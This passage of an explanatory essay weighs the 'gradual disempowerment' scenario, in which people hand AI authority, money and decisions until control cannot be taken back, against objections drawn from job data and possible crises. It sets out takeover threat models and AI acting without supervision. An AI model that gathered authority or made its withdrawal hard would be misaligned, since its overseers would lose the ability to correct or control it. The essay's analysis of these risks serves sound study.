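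Another objection is that AI systems have owners, so power would go to a few rich people rather than to machines. That would still be bad for everyone else, but it would not be an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to oversee. Shareholders keep some control over companies they don't run because they can replace the managers. AI owners' control may likewise depend on being able to switch to something else when they dislike the results.

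Kulveit and colleagues think people could give up too much control to AI even if every system served its user faithfully, because each would serve its user's immediate goals. Similarly, every satellite navigation device can do what its driver wants and the road still jams. People could ask faithful systems to warn them before they gave up too much, and they might also agree on rules for AI comparable to the congestion charges that have reduced traffic in cities. Agreement would be harder if the rules had to cover rival countries.

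The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption seems doubtful, since mass unemployment could lead to riots, bans or a financial crisis that cuts off investment in AI. But such a crisis would help only if it came while people still had enough influence to take advantage of it.

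The evidence on jobs also favours the sceptics so far. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown even though they use AI enthusiastically, and that the number of translators has stayed about the same even though machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago. When a service gets cheaper, people often buy more of it. But this protects workers only while some part of the job needs a person, so theahura's question of whether AI will eventually do everything still matters.

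### Losing control without a seizure of power

Dwarkesh Patel's point that power comes from authority and trust is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take power just by outwitting people. Gradual disempowerment is consistent with that point. In this scenario, boards, ministries and voters give the AI authority because it has earned their trust. They also give it the local knowledge, money and access that a hostile AI would find hard to obtain in secret.

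This route therefore requires only AI that can do most jobs about as well as people, and enough competition that those who hold back lose out. It could happen without an intelligence explosion or any AI that wants power. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have more time to object, but the loss of control could also be harder to notice. Narayanan warns that treating AI agents as black boxes will lead us to "gradually give up control over time". He and Kulveit's group disagree mainly about whether people will manage to resist.

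The hardest claim to establish is that people could not take control back. A parliament could legally withdraw an AI's authority at any time, but this would become harder in practice the longer people had relied on the AI. A tax office could return to its old methods after using AI for a month, but if it had dismissed its human staff 20 years earlier, it would have to train new staff while the government went without revenue.

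Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the transfer of control to AI directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. GDP and employment figures do not measure this. A bank that let AI decide every loan might employ as many people as before and produce about the same output.
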